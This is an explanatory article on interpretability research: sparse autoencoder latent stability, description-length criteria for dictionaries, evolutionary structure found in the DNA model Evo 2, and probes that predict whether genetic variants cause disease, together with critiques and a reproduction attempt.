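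The unstable latents have less effect on the model. Because unstable latents rarely activate, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable ones, but this still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Unstable latents also tend to respond to surface patterns, such as fragments of words.

Together, the unstable latents of one run cover much the same region of activation space as those of another, so they aren't simply noise. This could happen if a network stores several related features in a single plane, because many different sets of directions can describe that plane and each run may learn a different set. When Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data like this, the features in the shared plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the others almost always reappeared. They caution that this may not explain every unstable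 latent in a real model.

Newer methods aim for better agreement between runs. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports more similar dictionaries across runs on Gemma 2 2B. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports the same for several vision and language models, using a method that computes a sparse code for each input separately during training. Agreement would make SAE results easier to reproduce, but it wouldn't make the latents atomic. Training rewards combining features that occur together, so every run might learn the same "blue square" latent.

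### Choosing an explanation by its length

If sparsity encourages these combinations, a different measure of simplicity might discourage them. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) propose one in *Interpretability as Compression*, on which Ayonrinde and Pearce are joint first authors. They treat an SAE as a way to communicate activations. The sender transmits the decoder once, then the latent activations for each input, and the receiver uses them to reconstruct the original activations approximately. The best SAE is the one that needs the fewest bits while keeping the error below a chosen limit. This criterion applies the minimum description length (MDL) principle, a version of Occam's razor.

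A short message is not necessarily a readable one, as anyone who has opened a compressed file in a text editor knows. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a condition called independent additivity. If e(z) is the explanation of a set of latent activations, then

e(z) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + … + e(zₘ).

The condition means that a person can understand each latent separately and then combine the explanations. Otherwise they might have to consider how the latents interact, and 25,000 latents form more than 300 million pairs. An ordinary SAE decoder meets the condition because each latent adds its own vector. A powerful nonlinear decoder might compress the activations further, but the meaning of one latent could then depend on all the others.

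The condition also determines how to count bits, since the cost of a message is now the sum of the costs of its latents. A rough upper limit is

DL ≲ L0(B + log₂ D),

where DL is the description length, D is the dictionary size and B is the number of bits for each activation's value. Each active latent costs B bits for its value and log₂ D bits to say which latent it is. Lowering L0 saves bits, but it usually requires a larger dictionary to keep the same accuracy, which makes each latent more expensive to identify.

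Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-2, using B = 7. They compare a published SAE with two extremes. One sends all 768 raw activations. The other gives every possible sequence of 128 tokens from GPT-2's 50,257-token vocabulary its own latent, so only one latent is active at a time ("one-hot" coding).

| Method | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, 65 of 25,000 latents active | 65 × (7 + log₂ 25,000) | 1,405 |
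| One-hot coding | 7 + 128 × log₂ 50,257 | 2,006 |
| Raw activations | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |

*Interpretability as Compression* gives 13,993 bits for one-hot coding, which doesn't follow from its formula. In the comments on an earlier version, a reader called Seonglae could only reproduce 1,999. One of the authors explained that they had multiplied 1,999 by the 7 bits for the value, but the formula adds those bits. The author pointed out that 1,999 is still more than the SAE's 1,405. The SAE remains the shortest, but with the corrected figure one-hot coding easily beats raw activations, so the penalty for extreme sparsity is much weaker than the paper suggests.

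The size of the decoder is the better argument against one-hot coding. The calculation leaves out the bits needed to send the decoder, which is reasonable for 25,000 directions and a large dataset. But the number of directions in a one-hot decoder would be 602 digits long, and no dataset could be large enough to make those bits negligible. The comparison also isn't at equal accuracy, as the authors acknowledge, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance while the extremes lose nothing.

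### When splitting pays

Description length gives a definite answer to when an SAE should split features. Take two features, A and B, which are each either on or off. An SAE can have one latent for each, with both active when the features occur together. Or it can have three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both", of which at most one is active. The reconstructions are identical. A latent that is active with probability p costs

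H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average. Suppose A and B are each on 10% of the time.

| A and B occur together | L0, separate | L0, split | Bits, separate | Bits, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 9% of the time | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.938 | 0.598 |

Splitting lowers L0 in both cases, so it always scores better on a sparsity measure. It reduces description length only when the features occur together often enough, here about 2.5% of the time or more. A separate latent for "both" wastes bits if A and B are independent, but the pair is a useful unit if they nearly always occur together.

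Being German, famous and a physicist go together in every mention of Einstein, so a combined Einstein latent might well be the shorter explanation under MDL, even though it is not atomic. MDL can rule out some pointless combinations, but it isn't a method for finding the smallest parts.

Minimising description length can also favour hierarchies. An ordinary SAE might have one latent for birds and another for all other animals. A hierarchical code would first send whether the input mentions an animal and then, only if it does, whether the animal is a bird. If 20% of inputs mention an animal and half of those are birds, the hierarchy takes 0.922 bits and the flat version 0.938. The hierarchy has a higher L0, 0.3 rather than 0.2, so choosing the sparser version would rule it out.

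Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their principle on the MNIST digits. They trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities to the same reconstruction error and calculated the description length of each. Very sparse, wide SAEs learned latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset, while dense, narrow ones learned small fragments. An SAE between these extremes had the shortest description length, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

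Strokes are a sensible way to describe digits, but this is one small dataset, and people can easily see what a good description of it looks like. The paper has no equivalent experiment on a language model, since its GPT-2 figures are only calculations from published settings. It therefore doesn't show whether the SAE with the shortest description length for a language model would have more interpretable latents or fewer unwanted splits. Finding that SAE would also take a lot of compute, because the method involves training and comparing many SAEs. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest building description length into the training loss instead.

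Other researchers have since used the principle. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses it to compare ordinary SAEs with ones whose latents are grouped into small blocks, so that a concept can occupy several dimensions. On a vision model, descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), including Ayonrinde, make description length part of a general mathematical framework for explaining networks.

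## What has he found inside models of DNA?

Nobody has a list of the correct features of a language model, so Pearce and his co-authors could not check whether the latents they decomposed were the right ones. Biology has records that come closer to such a list. Geneticists have worked out how closely thousands of species are related, and clinicians have recorded which mutations cause disease. At Goodfire, Pearce has used both kinds of record to test what researchers can find in a DNA model's activations, without decomposing the model's weights.

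Evo 2 is a model that predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. The Arc Institute, a research organisation, and its partners trained it on 9 trillion letters from all domains of life, and it can process a million letters at once. Pearce co-authored the paper that introduced it, Brixi et al. (2026), *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, which *Nature* published in March 2026.

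### The tree of life

In August 2025, Pearce, Elana Simon, Michael Byun and Daniel Balsam published *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2*, a Goodfire study of whether the model's activations reflect the ancestry of species. Biologists record ancestry in a phylogenetic tree, where longer branches represent more genetic change. The evolutionary distance between two species is the total length of the branches connecting them.

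*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), a later attempt to reproduce the study, describes the method. Pearce and his co-authors sampled 4,000-letter stretches of DNA from more than 2,400 species of bacteria, covering about 5% of each genome. They ran each stretch through Evo 2 and averaged the activations at layer 24 (of 32) over the last 2,000 letters, so that the model always had some context. They then averaged across each species' stretches to get one point per species in activation space.

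The simplest test compared the angle between two species' points with their evolutionary distance. Closely related species tended to have smaller angles, and the rank correlation between angle and distance was 0.80. The relationship wasn't linear, possibly because the points lie on a curved surface.

Suppose some species lie along a half circle of radius 1. Two species a quarter of a circle apart are 1.57 apart along the curve and 1.41 apart in a straight line. For species at opposite ends of the half circle, the distance along the curve doubles to 3.14, but the straight-line distance rises only to 2 because the line cuts across the middle. For species close together, the two distances are almost identical. Angles can behave the same way if the surface bends in enough dimensions.

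Pearce and his co-authors therefore built long distances out of short hops. They linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and found the shortest path through these links between every pair of species. The path lengths had a correlation of 0.78 with evolutionary distance, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. (The earlier figure of 0.80 compares only rankings, so it doesn't mean that the paths did worse.)

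They also trained a linear projection from the activations to ten dimensions so that the angle between two species in the smaller space would predict their evolutionary distance. To test it, they held out about a fifth of the species in whole branches of the tree, because otherwise most test species would have had close relatives in the training set, making the test too easy. The correlation on the held-out branches was 0.98.

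Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a May 2026 essay that Pearce did not write, cites the study as evidence that networks often represent concepts on curved surfaces. If so, SAE latents may be the wrong kind of unit for some concepts. In one of the essay's examples, words that rhyme with "-ore" lie along a curve in a language model's activations, with worse rhymes further along. An SAE covered this curve with 23 latents, including one for words beginning with "Hor" and another for the prefix "Port". None of their labels mentioned rhyme, so someone reading only the labels would probably miss the pattern.

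### A weaker result the second time

Jake Yukich and a fellow participant in ARENA, a training course in AI safety, did the reproduction in October 2025. They had one GPU and four and a half days, and used 2,458 species. They found the same general pattern, but all their correlations were much lower. Major classes of bacteria did separate more clearly after the projection.

| Compared with evolutionary distance | Goodfire | ARENA |
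|---|---|---|
| Angle between activations (rank correlation) | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Shortest path through neighbours | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Angle after the learned projection | 0.98 | 0.504 |

They think the most likely reason is how the data was chosen and processed. Their species came from three files of Evo 2's training data, which may contain too many species from some lineages and too few from others. In a thinly covered part of the tree, a species' 27 nearest neighbours may not be close relatives. They couldn't copy Goodfire's selection because the original post doesn't specify it. The post also leaves out some of the settings for training the projection.

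They also point out that the two projection figures aren't directly comparable, because they tested their projection on the same species they had trained it on. But that should have raised their score, which makes the gap harder to explain. The gap is also widest for the plain angles, which involve neither the neighbour graph nor the projection. This suggests that the gap comes from the species or from how one of the teams extracted the activations. The reproduction is therefore much stronger evidence that the pattern exists than that the figure of 0.98 is right.

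### Does Evo 2 use a tree?

Even a correlation of 0.98 might not mean that the model has learned about evolution. In an online discussion of the study, one critic argued that a model will naturally give similar activations to similar DNA, and related species have similar DNA. Suppose that evolution only ever changed single letters, and someone turned each genome into a list of numbers recording the letter at each position. The distances between lists would track evolutionary distance very well, even though the lists would only restate the DNA sequence.

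Goodfire's researchers had tried to separate ancestry from sequence similarity, and averaging over many stretches of DNA prevents a letter-by-letter comparison. Another commenter replied that averaging preserves genome-wide properties, such as the proportion of Gs and Cs or the frequency of each short string of letters. These also tend to be similar in related species. The commenter thought a better test would be to build a tree from the activations and compare its branching with the known tree, because biologists care about the branching and a table of distances summarizes it poorly.

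A researcher who had cited the study argued in its defense that the structure is compact and detectable, which is some evidence that the model uses it. The critic agreed but thought the evidence very weak, because the same structure would appear in a model that did not use it. If distances in the full space track ancestry, even a random projection to fewer dimensions will roughly preserve them. The critic also compared activations to a computer's memory during a video game, which probably contains enough information to tell whether the player is tired, even though the game never computes this.

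Random projections don't explain the whole result. A random projection can only preserve a relationship that is already there, whereas the learned projection gave a very close fit on branches it had not been trained on. But the researchers fitted the learned projection to the tree, so its success shows that the information is available in the activations, but not that Evo 2 relies on it. Part of Evo 2's training data also includes tags that name an organism's taxonomic group, according to *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2*. These tags may have helped the model learn about ancestry.

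A more direct test would be to change the activations and watch the output. Goodfire's essay gives an example from a small model that predicts images of a car in a valley. The activations for different positions of the car form a curve. When the researchers moved the activations along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly along the hill, but moving them in a straight line garbled the image or made the car jump to another place. A similar test on Evo 2 would move one species' activations along the surface towards another's and check whether the predicted DNA changed to match.

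### Predicting which mutations cause disease

Whether Evo 2 itself uses the information matters less for medical predictions, as long as a second model can extract it. When a child has symptoms of a rare genetic condition, a genetic counsellor looks up the child's variants (differences from the reference genome) in ClinVar, a public database. It lists about 4.2 million variants, but the effects of roughly 2 million are uncertain, so families can wait years for a diagnosis.

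In *EVEE*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2026) worked with Mayo Clinic researchers to train a probe that predicts whether a genetic variant causes disease. A probe is a small classifier that takes another model's activations as input. They ran Evo 2 on the reference sequence and on the same sequence with the variant, then gave the probe the difference between the two sets of activations. They kept Evo 2's weights fixed, and according to Goodfire, the model's training data had included no human genetic variation.

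A stretch of DNA produces a set of activations at each position, but the probe needs a single summary of fixed size. The usual summary is the mean over all positions, which loses information about which features occur together. Dooms, Wang and Pearce at Goodfire illustrate this with proteins that attach to RNA only where a certain sequence, called a motif, is inside a loop. Suppose one activation is 1 where the motif is present and another is 1 where there is a loop. Averaging each separately gives the share of positions with the motif and the share with a loop, but not whether the motif is inside a loop.

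| RNA | Position 1 (motif, loop) | Position 2 (motif, loop) | Mean (motif, loop) | Mean of motif × loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, motif inside the loop | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, motif outside the loop | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

The protein can attach only to A. The ordinary means are identical, but the mean of the product separates the two.

Covariance pooling calculates this product for every pair of activations. If X is a table with one row for each of T positions, the summary is

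C = XᵀX / T.

This keeps a record of which activations are large together but discards their order along the sequence. (It isn't strictly a covariance, because the researchers don't subtract the means first. They found that doing so brought no improvement.) Evo 2 has 4,096 activations per position at the layer used in the tree study, which would give C nearly 17 million entries. The researchers therefore learn two projections, L and R, that first reduce the activations to a smaller number of dimensions:

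M = (XL)ᵀ(XR) / T.

In small tests on another DNA model, NTv3, covariance pooling did better than the mean. It raised R², the share of variation explained, by 52.9% when predicting 39 measurements of genome activity, and improved the score by 8.4% when predicting which of 763 biological terms apply to a gene. The researchers describe these experiments as sanity checks.

Others have started to reuse the probe. *A Frozen Plant DNA Language Model for Computational Prioritization and Functional Annotation* adapts it to variants in melons. In *MAPS*, Goodfire researcher ching-goodfire applied covariance pooling to a protein model and got scores of about 0.945 on 12,565 ClinVar variants, using test proteins unrelated to those in training. The published results don't compare covariance pooling with mean pooling, so they don't show how much it contributed.

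### How good are the predictions?

These scores, like those in *EVEE*, are AUROCs, which measure the probability that a randomly chosen harmful variant gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Evo 2 probe scored 0.997 on about 839,000 single-letter variants from ClinVar, so it puts about three in every thousand such pairs in the wrong order. It scored 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, which it wasn't trained on.

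Pearce and his co-authors report that the probe beats existing tools, some of which cover far fewer variants. AlphaMissense, for example, handles only mutations that swap one amino acid in a protein for another, so it misses those that cause disease by disrupting gene regulation. The probe's predictions also generalized to laboratory measurements of the effects of many mutations in four genes, including the cancer genes BRCA1 and BRCA2.

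An AUROC over the whole genome can still overstate a model's accuracy. In *Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions*, Lu, Lin and Brandes (2026) tested large models and found that their scores were inflated because harmful variants are much more common in some parts of the genome than in others.

Suppose, for example, that 90 of 100 variants in one region are harmful, but only 10 of 100 in another. A predictor that gives every variant in the first region the same high score, and every variant in the second the same low score, has an overall AUROC of 0.90. But within either region it does no better than guessing, so it doesn't help a doctor who already knows where the variant is.

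Lu and colleagues' abstract does not name the Evo 2 probe. Pearce and his co-authors also compare their probe with other tools separately for different types of variant, and report that it still does best. The inflation is therefore unlikely to explain its lead, but it is a reason to give those separate comparisons more weight than the 0.997.

### Explaining a prediction

A doctor also needs to know what a variant might be doing. The researchers trained further probes to recognise known biological features, such as the sites where a cell cuts and joins RNA, and measured how much each variant changed the probes' outputs. A language model then writes an explanation based on these changes, the disease score and background on the gene. The results are free to use in the Evo Variant Effect Explorer (EVEE). The dataset behind it, *EVEE* (2026), has roughly 4,900 additional probe outputs for each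 of 4,252,870 variants.

The researchers tested the explanations by having a language model mark them for accuracy, specificity and coverage of the mechanism. Explanations for 154 variants with well-established effects scored 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations written from only basic information about the variant, so the probes seem to add something useful. But a model did the marking, and the test used well-understood variants, while the explorer would be most valuable for the 2 million uncertain ones.

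The explanations also come from different probes than the disease score. They describe other changes in Evo 2's activations, which may not be what led the disease-score probe to score a variant as harmful. They are hypotheses about the biology more than accounts of how that probe made its prediction.

Goodfire also acknowledges that the feature probes can find only mechanisms that biologists already know and have labelled. It suggests that SAEs, which need no labels, could help to find new ones. The work was a preprint under peer review when Goodfire announced it in April 2026, and the predictions still need laboratory tests.
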